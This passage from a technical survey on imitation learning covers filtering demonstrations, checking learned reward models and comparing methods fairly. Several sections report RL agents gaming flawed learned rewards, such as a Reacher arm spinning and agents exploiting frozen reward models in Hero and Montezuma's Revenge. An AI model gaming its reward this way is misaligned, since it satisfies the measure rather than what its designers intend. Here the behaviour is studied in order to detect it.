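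*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method, CUPID, that follows this advice more directly. It trains a policy, runs it, and keeps the demonstrations that contribute most to the policy's success. One argument for this is that a demonstration can complete the task and still harm the policy. The drawback is that the robot has to run an imperfect policy.

### A fast metric for shaky demonstrations

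Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, avoid running a policy. They treat the position of the robot's hand as a signal, split it into frequencies with a Fourier transform, and add up the power. For a recording of $T$ steps with hand coordinates $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the score is proportional to

$$W = \sum_{d=1}^{3}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_d(t)\,e^{-2\pi i k t/T}\right|^2$$

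A low $W$ is supposed to mean a smooth, skilled movement. However, by a standard identity (Parseval's theorem), the sum over all frequencies equals

$$W = T\sum_{d=1}^{3}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_d(t)^2$$

which does not depend on the order of the positions. The smooth path 0, 1, 2, 3 and the jerky path 0, 3, 1, 2 both give $W = 4 \times 14 = 56$. By this formula, the score mainly measures how long a recording is and how far the hand is from the origin. Unskilled operators take longer, so the score can still pick out their demonstrations, but this is the same reliance on length that misled Bedi's metrics. Sojib and colleagues compared $W$ with path length and jerkiness, and it ranked demonstrations better than either.

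Whatever the score measures, it is often useful and quick to compute. It ranks a data set in ten seconds, while CUPID takes about six hours. Sojib and colleagues removed the worst-scoring half of the demonstrations from robomimic and from a set recorded by 15 lay users, then trained policies on the rest. Averaged over two tasks per data set, success rose from 63% to 89% when policies observed object positions, but only from about 53% to 60% when they observed images. Filtering by the operators' known skill gave 61% with images, so there was little more to gain from filtering. CUPID gave no average improvement with images in these tests.

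Sojib and colleagues also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a real robot to open a microwave. They fine-tuned a pretrained policy on each person's 15 to 20 demonstrations. Removing the worst 40% raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%. All five policies improved, but the smallest gain was one extra success in 20 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that a smooth demonstration that fails at the task can still get a good score.

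### What the operator sees

Filtering discards work people have already done. Another option is to help them give better demonstrations. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices and four experts each make 100 attempts at putting a mug in a box with a simulated robot hand. One group of six novices saw the hand's real shape. Another saw 11 coloured dots at its joints and fingertips. A third saw the same dots, but only those on the thumb and index finger were coloured.

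The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations per group. One kind of policy received the robot's joint measurements and a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera. The other received the positions of the 11 dots and of two points on the mug. The table shows how often the policies succeeded within 400 steps.

| What the operator saw | Successful demonstrations | Policy with point cloud | Policy with dots |
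|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| All dots coloured | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index dots coloured | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Real hand (experts) | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

Colouring only the thumb and index finger gave the most successful demonstrations and, on four of five measures of movement, the most consistent ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured consistency by how much each person's successful attempts varied relative to that person's average. Yet these demonstrations produced the weakest novice policy with the point cloud and the strongest with the dots. Demonstrations therefore need to be consistent in what the policy observes, so consistency is linked to visibility.

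The one-point lead in the last column is too small to matter. The 11-point gain from switching policies is more reliable because it appeared in all five training runs. But the study covers only one task, the coloured dots also brightened near the mug, and the dot-based policy had an idealised way of locating the mug.

### Choosing what to do with the recordings

Filtering, ranking and weighting cannot supply information that the recordings lack, so it makes sense to check visibility and coverage first.

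1. **Check the input.** Have a person try the task using exactly what the learner receives, including the masks and the reduced resolution. If this person cannot do it, restore the missing information or re-collect demonstrations from people who see only that input.
2. **Look for gaps.** Train a first policy on everything and watch where it fails. If no recording shows those situations, re-collect there, for example by having a person take over when the agent gets stuck. Filtering would only widen the gaps.
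3. **Rank if the agent can practise** and the recordings clearly differ in outcome. Have several people judge the same pairs and leave out those on which they disagree. Frequent disagreement is a warning, as the Enduro labels show.
4. **Filter if the agent cannot practise** and enough good recordings would remain. Choose a metric that suits the likely fault, and make sure it is not just measuring length. Then compare the resulting policy with one trained after removing the same number of recordings at random. If the score is hidden, a person has to judge these test attempts. Kanervisto and colleagues' clones show both sides of the choice, since keeping only the best Q\*bert games helped greatly but keeping too few hurt.
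5. **Weight if discarding recordings would cost too much coverage.** The methods make different assumptions. According to Pan and colleagues, robust imitation learning needs good data to be in the majority, and a method called ILEED treats mistakes as random actions. Their own method drops both assumptions but needs to know who made each recording, and the demonstrators must differ in skill.
6. **Re-collect if even the best recordings are poor** and the agent cannot practise. A smaller set from one skilled operator may be worth more than a larger mixed one, and a better display may help the operators who are available.

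## Testing a learned reward before and after optimising it

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent trained on a learned reward can score badly: the reward model may not fit the labels, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, the labels may contain mistakes, or the labellers may want something other than a high score. A high score does not prove that the reward is right. Researchers therefore examine the reward itself, but each of the usual checks covers only some of the possible faults.

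| Check | When | Needs the true return? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out preferences | Before training the policy | No | Errors on behaviour unlike the labelled clips |
| Predicted against true return on better behaviour | Before | Yes | Exploits that none of the tested agents use |
| Maps of influential pixels | Before | No | Whether the reward for a feature has the right sign and size |
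| Comparison with a reward of +1 per step | After | Yes | Faults other than rewarding survival |
| Watching the trained policy | After | No | Exploits that a different training run would find |

### Accuracy on held-out preferences

The easiest check is to hold out some of the labels and measure how often the reward model predicts them correctly. The test pairs should come from different trajectories from the training pairs, because clips from the same trajectory look alike.

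Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a good test result guarantees little. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they generated trajectories by adding different amounts of random noise to a trained agent's actions, and a program labelled 52,326 pairs of these trajectories using the true reward. They then trained one policy on the reward learned from these labels and another on the true reward.

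| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return, policy trained on learned reward | Learned return, policy trained on true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher return than the better one, so the reinforcement learning had worked and the learned reward was wrong. The same comparison can instead show that the reinforcement learning failed. For a simulated running robot, the learned reward gave 816 to the policy trained on the true reward and only 191 to the policy trained on the learned reward. An experimenter who cannot see the score could make a similar comparison using good demonstrations.

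In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Fast joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the network gave a small reward for speed. Spinning was so fast that this small error outweighed everything else. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth instead of a lower absolute distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The held-out pairs could not reveal either fault because they came from the same kinds of trajectories as the training pairs.

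### What makes causal confusion worse

Causal confusion affects learned rewards as well as cloned policies. Tien and colleagues varied several conditions to see what contributes to it.

**Distractor features.** Eight of the 13 numbers that describe the state in Reacher have no effect on the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as more were put back. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs did not help, because the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which is relevant.

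In one test, labels were wrong at exactly the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, just under 3%. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. Across the tests with noisy labels, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models trained on less data that reached 98.5%.

**Partial observability.** Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the feeding robot. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded in 99% of attempts, so the policy did not need this information. When the reward was learned without it, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the reward network had all the relevant inputs.

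**Complex features.** The scratching task requires touching the right spot, moving along the skin and not pressing too hard. The reward network received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch but did not learn to combine them, even with more data or a larger network. Adding one input indicating whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance.

None of these experiments used images, so their numbers do not carry over to Atari. The same causes probably apply, though, because most of an Atari image is irrelevant to the reward and no single input indicates whether a brick has broken. The result on partial observability also suggests that masking displays such as Seaquest's oxygen meter could be harmful.

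Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to study this fault when the set of trajectories is fixed in advance. In one task, the agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. A skilled agent stops only at the goal, so the network may learn to reward calm water. Poor trajectories made up at most 10% of the data, so there were few examples of an agent stopping in the wrong place.

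IMPEC sorts trajectories into a single ranked list. It chooses the next trajectory by expected information gain, then asks a few questions to find its place in the list, which gives its ranking against all the others. In 25 runs, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary preference learning failed six times, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). IMPEC had the higher average return on all six tasks, with five runs each, but the difference was significant at the 5% level on only one.

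More labels also made ordinary preference learning more consistent, but it still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons and needed 1,500 to match the consistency of IMPEC with 300. The inputs were again short lists of numbers, not images.

### Predicted and true return on better behaviour

A harder test is whether the reward correctly ranks behaviour that is better than anything in the training data. Researchers take agents of known skill, add up the learned reward over their games and plot the totals against the true returns. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX's extrapolation this way. If the learned reward differs from the true reward only by a scale factor and a constant added at each step, games of equal length fall on a straight line.

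How closely a learned reward matches the game score can depend on the length of play. Ibarz and colleagues compared the two over 25 steps and over 1,000. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its tiles, the reward learned from human labels did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two within 25 steps, but it matched the score well over 1,000. They warn that an agent may still exploit a reward that matches only roughly over short intervals, in games where it can profit from badly timed rewards.

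Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that predicted returns can also match actual scores because of game length. They tested a learned reward for Beam Rider on four agents whose average scores ranged from 481 to 2,587. The predicted returns had a correlation of 0.998 with these scores, but game length had a correlation of 0.997, so it would have predicted the scores almost as well.

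Comparing equal lengths of play removes the effect of survival time on predicted return. In Space Invaders, a recording of a player who hid behind a barrier without shooting had a predicted return of 83.0, while one of a player who shot only every other column of aliens had 56.2, because the player who hid survived longer. When Brown, Coleman and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps, the three recordings with the highest game scores also had the three highest predicted returns.

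Those recordings suggest that the test can work without a score if someone records deliberately bad play. For Beam Rider, one of the researchers recorded good play, poor play, play that moved and fired but avoided hitting anything, and play that sought out enemy fire. The four recordings were equally long, and the learned reward ranked them correctly, with returns of 12.4, 10.7, 8.4 and 6.6. This test covers only the kinds of bad play that somebody thinks of.

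Tien and colleagues also compared learned rewards with the true reward using EPIC, a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent. On the data used for reward learning, a reward trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). But on the data that agents produced during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130), so a test on the reward-learning data would have made the worse reward look better.

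### Maps of influential pixels

Another check is to find which parts of the image affect the reward. Brown and colleagues covered a 3-by-3 square of pixels with the background colour, recorded how much the predicted reward changed, and repeated this for every position in each of the four stacked frames. They added up the absolute changes to make a heat map. They also searched for the screens with the highest and lowest predicted reward.

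Some results are reassuring. In Beam Rider, the best screen shows an enemy ship being destroyed and the worst shows the player's ship being destroyed. In Breakout, the best screen has many broken bricks and the worst has none.

The maps for Pong and Hero look sensible too. In Pong, the map highlights mainly the ball and partly the paddles. In Hero, the network gives its lowest reward to a screen where the player's own bomb kills the character, and the map highlights the character, the explosion and the wall that is still standing. Yet both rewards extrapolated poorly, and the Hero agent scored zero. A map of absolute changes can show that the ball matters, but not whether the network rewards winning the point or just keeping the ball in play.

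Tien and colleagues used gradients, which keep the sign and so show whether an input raises or lowers the reward. For Reacher, they found the small positive reward for joint speed this way. The gradient alone did not look alarming, and they saw the danger only when they also plotted how widely the speed varied while the arm was spinning. Such maps are easier to read when each input has a name, like joint speed, than when it is one pixel among thousands.

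### Comparison with a reward for survival

The D-REX experiments compared the learned reward with a survival reward of +1 per step, which in some games was enough to train a policy that beat the best demonstration. If the learned reward does no better than the survival reward, a high score is not evidence that the learned reward captured anything about the task beyond staying alive.

A quicker version of the test requires no training. Brown, Coleman and colleagues calculated the learned return of a policy that never does anything. In Beam Rider, this policy scores no points but survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. Its average learned return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of the four trained agents. Its learned reward per step was about 19 times lower than that agent's, but its games lasted 34 times as long.

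The idle policy is a useful test only where doing nothing prolongs the game. In Space Invaders the aliens soon shoot an idle player, and the learned reward correctly gave this policy a low return. A related check for robot evaluators is whether their scores track elapsed time, as many did on RRM-Bench-1K.

### Watching the trained policy

An agent can score high after training on a bad learned reward, or low after training on a good one, so someone has to look at what the agent does. T-REX's results in Q\*bert and Pong illustrate this.

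In Q\*bert, an enemy called Coily chases the player around the pyramid. The agent learned to lure Coily over the edge, a repeatable way to earn points that no demonstration showed. This produced a huge score even though the learned reward matched the true score poorly on better play. The trick probably increased the learned reward for some reason other than the points, such as keeping the player alive. The score doubled when T-REX trained on the paid workers' less accurate rankings, which is hard to explain if a higher score meant a more accurate reward.

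In Pong, T-REX outscored its best demonstration, but the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. This is likely because all 12 demonstrators lost. Better losing players hold out longer, so the reward learned to associate long games with good play. That association reverses among winning players, because a very strong player reaches 21 points quickly.

Of these checks, only watching the agent shows the behaviour the reward produces. But it covers one policy from one training run, and another agent may find a different exploit.

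### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model that had worked for one agent could be used to train another. For each of their nine games, they took the reward model from the most successful run with the full number of labels, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

A new agent trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, although its task should have been easier because it did not have to wait for the model to improve. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. As training went on in these games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model overvalued, a problem known as reward hacking. The published curves show only one run for each of the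 three games.

The reward models' training loss would not have predicted these failures. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss was close to its minimum. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, yet the agent learned to play well. Ties explain part of this. If 90% of the pairs are ties, the lowest possible average loss is $0.9 \times 0.693 = 0.624$. A model that has learned nothing and gives every screen a reward of zero has a loss of 0.693, only 11% higher. Games with rare rewards produce many ties, so in those games a loss near the minimum is weak evidence that the model has learned anything.

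Such exploits did not last when labelling continued. Once the agent used one often, clips of it appeared in the comparisons, the annotator or oracle marked them as worse, and those labels corrected the reward model. Scores still dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. Methods such as T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before policy training starts, so they have no such correction.

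New labels do not always repair a reward. Tien and colleagues also retrained their reward during policy learning. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original data, and updated both the reward and the policy. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the policies remained poor. They did not establish why their result differed from that of Ibarz and colleagues, who used a different task, different inputs and a different training schedule.

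Trying to keep the agent close to the original data did not work either. Tien and colleagues trained a discriminator to recognise behaviour unlike the training data and reduced the reward for it. The agent exploited the discriminator's errors as well, and its performance became even worse.

### Bayesian REX and lower bounds on performance

All the checks so far treat the learned reward as a single function, although many rewards usually fit the same preferences. Bayesian REX, the method of Brown, Coleman and colleagues, keeps a large sample of them and calculates how a policy would do under each. It has five steps:

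1. A network learns to encode each stack of four frames as 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. It trains on the ranked demonstrations and on several tasks that need no labels, such as rebuilding the image, predicting the next encoding, and estimating how far apart two frames are. One of these tasks is to identify the demonstrator's action, so Bayesian REX needs recorded actions, unlike T-REX.
2. The encoding is then fixed, and the reward is a weighted sum of the 64 numbers, $\hat r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$.
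3. A program adds up the encodings over each demonstration $\tau$ to get $\Phi_\tau$. The total reward of the demonstration is then $w \cdot \Phi_\tau$ for any weights.
4. The program makes a small random change to $w$, rescales it to length 1, and calculates how probable the preferences are under the new weights.
5. It accepts the new weights if they make the preferences more probable. Otherwise it accepts them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old one, or keeps the old weights. It then returns to step 4.

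The probability in step 4 is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all the preferences, where the total reward of each demonstration $\tau$ is $w \cdot \Phi_\tau$.

The sampled weights approximate the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each reward is given the preferences. Each new sample needs a few multiplications because the images have already gone through the network. With 66 preferences, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Earlier Bayesian methods had to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every sample, which in Atari would take more than ten hours per sample.

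To evaluate a policy, the program plays 100 games with it, sums the encodings over each game, and averages these sums to get $\Phi_\pi$. For each sampled reward with weights $w$, the predicted return is $w \cdot \Phi_\pi$. The lower bound is the fifth percentile of these returns, so under the posterior the true return has a 95% probability of being at least that high.

Suppose the encoding has two features, the number of enemies destroyed and the number of steps survived, and we have sampled 20 rewards. Eighteen have weights of 1 and 0.002, and two have weights of 1 and −0.01. (Each weight vector has a length of approximately 1.) A competent agent destroys 40 enemies in 2,000 steps, while an idle agent destroys none in 100,000 steps.

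| Policy | Return under 18 rewards | Return under 2 rewards | Average | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 44 | 20 | 41.6 | 20 |
| Idle | 200 | −1,000 | 80 | −1,000 |

The idle agent has a higher average return than the competent one, but a worse lower bound. The preferences do not determine whether survival is good in itself, and the idle agent's return depends entirely on that. If all 20 rewards had given survival a weight of 0.002, the idle agent's lower bound would have been 200, and the bound would not have revealed the problem.

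Both outcomes occurred in Atari. In the table, the "best trained agent" is the highest-scoring of four agents that Brown, Coleman and colleagues had partly trained on the true score. The "Bayesian REX agent" trained on the single most probable reward in the sample.

| Game and policy | Average predicted return | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
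| Beam Rider, idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, Bayesian REX agent | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout, idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest, best trained agent | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest, idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

The bound correctly flags the idle policy in Beam Rider, but in Seaquest it ranks that policy far above every trained agent. In Breakout it wrongly flags the agent with by far the highest score, which has the lowest bound. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the preferences were consistent with breaking the upper bricks being bad.

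A few more rankings corrected these errors. After Brown, Coleman and colleagues ranked one game by the Breakout agent above all the demonstrations and one idle game below them, the agent's bound rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. In Seaquest, a single idle recording lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2. Like the online labels of Ibarz and colleagues, these corrections require someone to notice or think of the behaviour first.

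Simpler measures of uncertainty gave mixed results. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a reward network, failed to detect the idle policy in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. An ensemble of five T-REX networks gave the idle policy the lowest average return in all five games, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX failed. But it often ranked the other policies badly. In Seaquest, for example, it ranked the weakest of the four trained agents above the other three.

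The bound can also be too high for a policy trained on a reward from the same posterior. Over the first 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, the Bayesian REX agent had a lower bound of 38.1 and a score of 649, while an agent trained on the true score had a bound of 19.5 and a score of 2,135. Training had led the first agent to behaviour that scores too highly under the sampled rewards.

Fixing the encoding leaves out another source of uncertainty. The samples differ only in the 64 weights, so two screens with the same encoding get the same reward in every sample. The posterior then shows no uncertainty about the difference between them, however important it is. An encoding can easily omit a small object such as the ball in Pong, as Tucker and colleagues found with their autoencoders. In Space Invaders, the images that Brown, Coleman and colleagues rebuilt from the encoding seemed to leave out the player's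 ship, although the encoding may still have contained it. They state that the bounds are safe only if the encoding is good, the preferences are accurate and the sampling has explored the plausible weights well. They leave detecting missing features to future work.

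## Comparing methods fairly and choosing one

A learned reward can pass many checks and still produce a worse agent than plain cloning, so researchers also have to compare methods. A comparison shows which method is better only if certain conditions are the same for all of them:

- **Demonstrations.** Every method should learn from the same recordings. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) does this with a shared collection of recordings and runs every method with the same seeds.
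- **Access to actions and rewards.** *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* reports returns up to 130% higher than those of a standard DQN agent, using demonstrations without actions. But its agent also receives the environment's reward, so its scores do not compare with those of methods that work without one.
- **Practice.** Each agent should take the same number of steps in the environment.
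- **Human labels.** Hours matter as well as numbers, because judging two clips takes seconds and judging two whole games takes minutes.
- **Tuning.** Each method should get the same number of trial runs. If the hidden score guides the tuning, the result will be better than anyone could expect on a task without a score.
- **Network and reinforcement learning algorithm.** Otherwise a good reward can lose to a bad one because a weaker algorithm maximised it.
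- **Seeds.** Researchers should report all training runs and test them on new episodes.

Picking the best of several results inflates scores. In *DexSuite*, Houssaini, He and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies trained by behavior cloning at regular points in training, with 50 attempts each time, and kept the best version of each policy. For ACT, a policy that predicts chunks of actions, the chosen versions' success rates were 7 percentage points lower on average when tested again with new seeds.

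Reporting the best of three training runs has a similar effect. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which favours methods whose scores vary more between runs.

### Baselines for T-REX and D-REX

The T-REX and D-REX experiments both report the best of three runs. They compare the new method with the older baselines shown in the table, where BCO stands for behavioural cloning from observation.

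| Game | T-REX experiments: average demonstration | BCO | GAIL | D-REX experiments: average demonstration | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 568 | 355.5 | 1,524 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 13 | 0.28 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 8 | 0.28 | 85.5 | 62.4 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 2,167 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −15.6 | −21 | −21 | 3.7 | −3.4 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 150 | 0 | 770 | 737.5 |
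| Seaquest | 373.3 | 0 | 0 | 524 | 554 |
| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 88 | 370.2 | 538.5 | 364.8 |

In the T-REX experiments, BCO scored below the average demonstration in all eight games and GAIL did so in seven. T-REX itself fell below it only in Hero. However, the three methods did not work under the same conditions:

| Condition | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12 games of varying quality | The same 12 games | 10 games by the agent that had produced the best of the 12 |
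| Recorded actions | No | No | Yes |
| Ranking | Yes | No | No |
| Tuning | One set-up for all games except Enduro | Several attempts to clone only the best games, without improvement | Settings chosen on Breakout and Pong with expert demonstrations |

BCO had much less experience of the games than T-REX. Its inverse model trained on 20,000 steps of random play, while the T-REX agent practised for 50 million frames, or about 600 times as long. BCO also imitated all 12 demonstrations equally, including the worst. Its scores in Q\*bert and Space Invaders were slightly below those that Kanervisto and colleagues measured for random play, so it was a very weak baseline. Cloning with recorded actions did much better in the D-REX experiments, where it came close to or beat the average demonstration in most games.

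GAIL had better demonstrations than T-REX and also had the actions, so poor data cannot explain why it lost, but a poor implementation might. Between the T-REX and D-REX experiments, the best demonstration in Q\*bert rose from 800 to 850, while GAIL's score rose from 0 to 737.5. In Seaquest, the best demonstration rose from 600 to 720 and GAIL's score from 0 to 554. These small differences in the demonstrations are unlikely to account for such large gains. GAIL also improved in Pong, from −21 to −3.4, but the demonstrator there was much better too, which may explain the gain.

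For the D-REX experiments, Brown, Goo and Niekum adapted a standard implementation of GAIL to images, with one policy update for every discriminator update. In Pong, both GAIL and the clone beat D-REX. The same three researchers ran both sets of experiments, yet GAIL's results changed from complete failure to roughly the demonstrator's level in several games. A single GAIL score is therefore weak evidence about GAIL in general.

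### The average gain of 39%

The average gain of 39% that Brown, Goo and Niekum report for D-REX is the mean of the percentage changes from the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders:

$$\frac{226 + 61 + 85 - 168 + 11 + 21}{6} = 39$$

Without Pong, the average gain is 81%. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and D-REX scored 23.5 points below the best demonstration's 14, a 168% loss. If scores ran from 0 to 42, the best demonstration would score 35, the same 23.5 points would be a 67% loss, and the average gain including Pong would be 56%. On the original scale, the percentage would be undefined if the best demonstration had been a draw, because a draw scores 0.

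The median gain is 41% on either scale. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses the interquartile mean, which also resists extreme values because it averages only the middle half of the results. But no average shows that D-REX failed badly in one game, so each game's score is still necessary.

### T-REX against comparisons with demonstrations

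Brown and colleagues also compare T-REX with the agents of Ibarz and colleagues, which learned from both demonstrations and clip comparisons. The table covers the seven games that both studies used.

| Game | Best demonstration, Ibarz and colleagues | Best demonstration, T-REX | Ratio | Agent of Ibarz and colleagues | T-REX agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 19,844 | 1,188 | 17 | 4,100 | 3,335.7 |
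| Breakout | 79 | 33 | 2.4 | 85 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 803 | 84 | 9.6 | 1,200 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 13,235 | 7.5 | 35,000 | 0 |
| Pong | 0 | −6 | – | 19 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 99,450 | 800 | 124 | 14,000 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 600 | 169 | 500 | 747.3 |

T-REX did better in three games and worse in four. Brown and colleagues mention its lead in Q\*bert and Seaquest but not in Breakout. They write that the demonstrations of Ibarz and colleagues were on average 38 times better, but the scores in the table give a mean ratio of 55 and a median of 13 over the six games where a ratio makes sense.

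They also contrast the 66 comparisons in a ranking of 12 games with 3,400 preference labels. The scores they quote match those Ibarz and colleagues obtained with their full schedule of 6,800 labels, so the difference may be twice as large. The gap in human time is much smaller, though. At 750 clip comparisons an hour, 3,400 labels take four and a half hours. If a game lasts five minutes, watching 12 games takes an hour, plus the time to rank them.

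Counting how often each agent beat its best demonstration is also misleading, because the demonstrations differed in quality. T-REX did so in seven of eight games and the agents of Ibarz and colleagues in three of nine, but in Q\*bert the best demonstration scored 800 points for T-REX and 99,450 for Ibarz and colleagues.

Other conditions also differed. Ibarz and colleagues had only four to seven demonstrations per game, but these included actions. Their agents used a DQN-type algorithm instead of PPO and trained four times as long. They averaged three runs, whereas T-REX's scores are the best of three. T-REX's results show that a ranking of poorly played games can sometimes replace good demonstrations and thousands of labels, but not which method would score higher with the same resources.

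### Seven methods with equal tuning

*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) kept far more conditions equal. It trained seven methods on the same recordings of a partly trained agent controlling four simulated robots. Each method had 20 tuning trials per robot and five final training runs, and every method that needed reinforcement learning used PPO.

Besides cloning, GAIL and AIRL, they tested four less common methods. FAIRL changes the formula that turns AIRL's discriminator into a reward. GMMIL replaces the discriminator with a fixed measure of similarity, and rewards steps that resemble the demonstrator's more than the agent's own. RED trains a network on the demonstrations and rewards steps similar to that training data. DRIL rewards steps for which several cloned policies make similar predictions.

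| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| RED | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |
| DRIL | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |
| PPO with the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |

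GMMIL came first or second on every robot. Cloning came first on two and last on Walker2D. The order of the other methods changed from robot to robot, so Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend trying methods without a discriminator first. Cloning also needs by far the least compute. On Hopper it trained in 18 seconds, compared with 44 minutes for GAIL. GMMIL took 59 minutes and needed over 14 gigabytes of memory, about 25 times as much as GAIL.

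The Walker2D results partly reflect the reinforcement learning algorithm. Even with the true reward, PPO reached less than half the demonstrator's return, so a method could have learned a good reward and still scored badly. The tuning also used the true return. The study's version of GAIL used AIRL's reward formula and a gradient penalty.

The inputs were measurements of the robot's body, which suit GMMIL better than images would. GMMIL's similarity measure cannot learn which inputs matter, so on raw pixels it would probably depend mostly on the background.

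### Cloning and GAIL from images

*An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on ten tasks with image inputs, using at least five seeds. Three tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, four from Procgen and three from MAGICAL, a benchmark that tests whether a policy still works when details such as appearance change.

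They trained cloning and GAIL with and without image augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as shifts or rotations). For GAIL, they augmented only the discriminator's images because training was unreliable when they also augmented the policy's. The Procgen scores below are for new levels.

| Task | Cloning | Cloning, augmented | GAIL | GAIL, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 617 | 690 | 75 | 449 |
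| Finger spin | 940 | 730 | 0 | 868 |
| Reacher | 452 | 874 | 89 | 221 |
| CoinRun | 6.5 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Fruitbot | 2.2 | 13.7 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Jumper | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Miner | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Match regions | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Move to corner | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Move to region | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With augmentation, cloning scored higher than GAIL in seven of the ten tasks, even though only GAIL could practise in the environment. But the result can depend heavily on a training detail such as augmentation. In finger spin, GAIL scored 868 and cloning 730 with augmentation, while GAIL scored 0 and cloning 940 without it. Augmentation probably hurt cloning in this task because the right action depends on the finger's angle, which changes when the image is rotated.

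The study mainly aimed to test representation learning, in which a network first learns to encode images through tasks that need no labels, such as reconstructing them. Five such methods gave little benefit over cloning with augmentation. Counting Procgen's training and new levels separately, nine of the 70 comparisons showed a significant improvement at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce three or four. Five of the nine were in the task of moving to a region, where cloning without augmentation did about as well.

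When the network learned the extra task and the policy together, the results improved fairly consistently in the Control Suite but not elsewhere. Chen and colleagues point out that testing only on the Control Suite would have led them to the wrong conclusion.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

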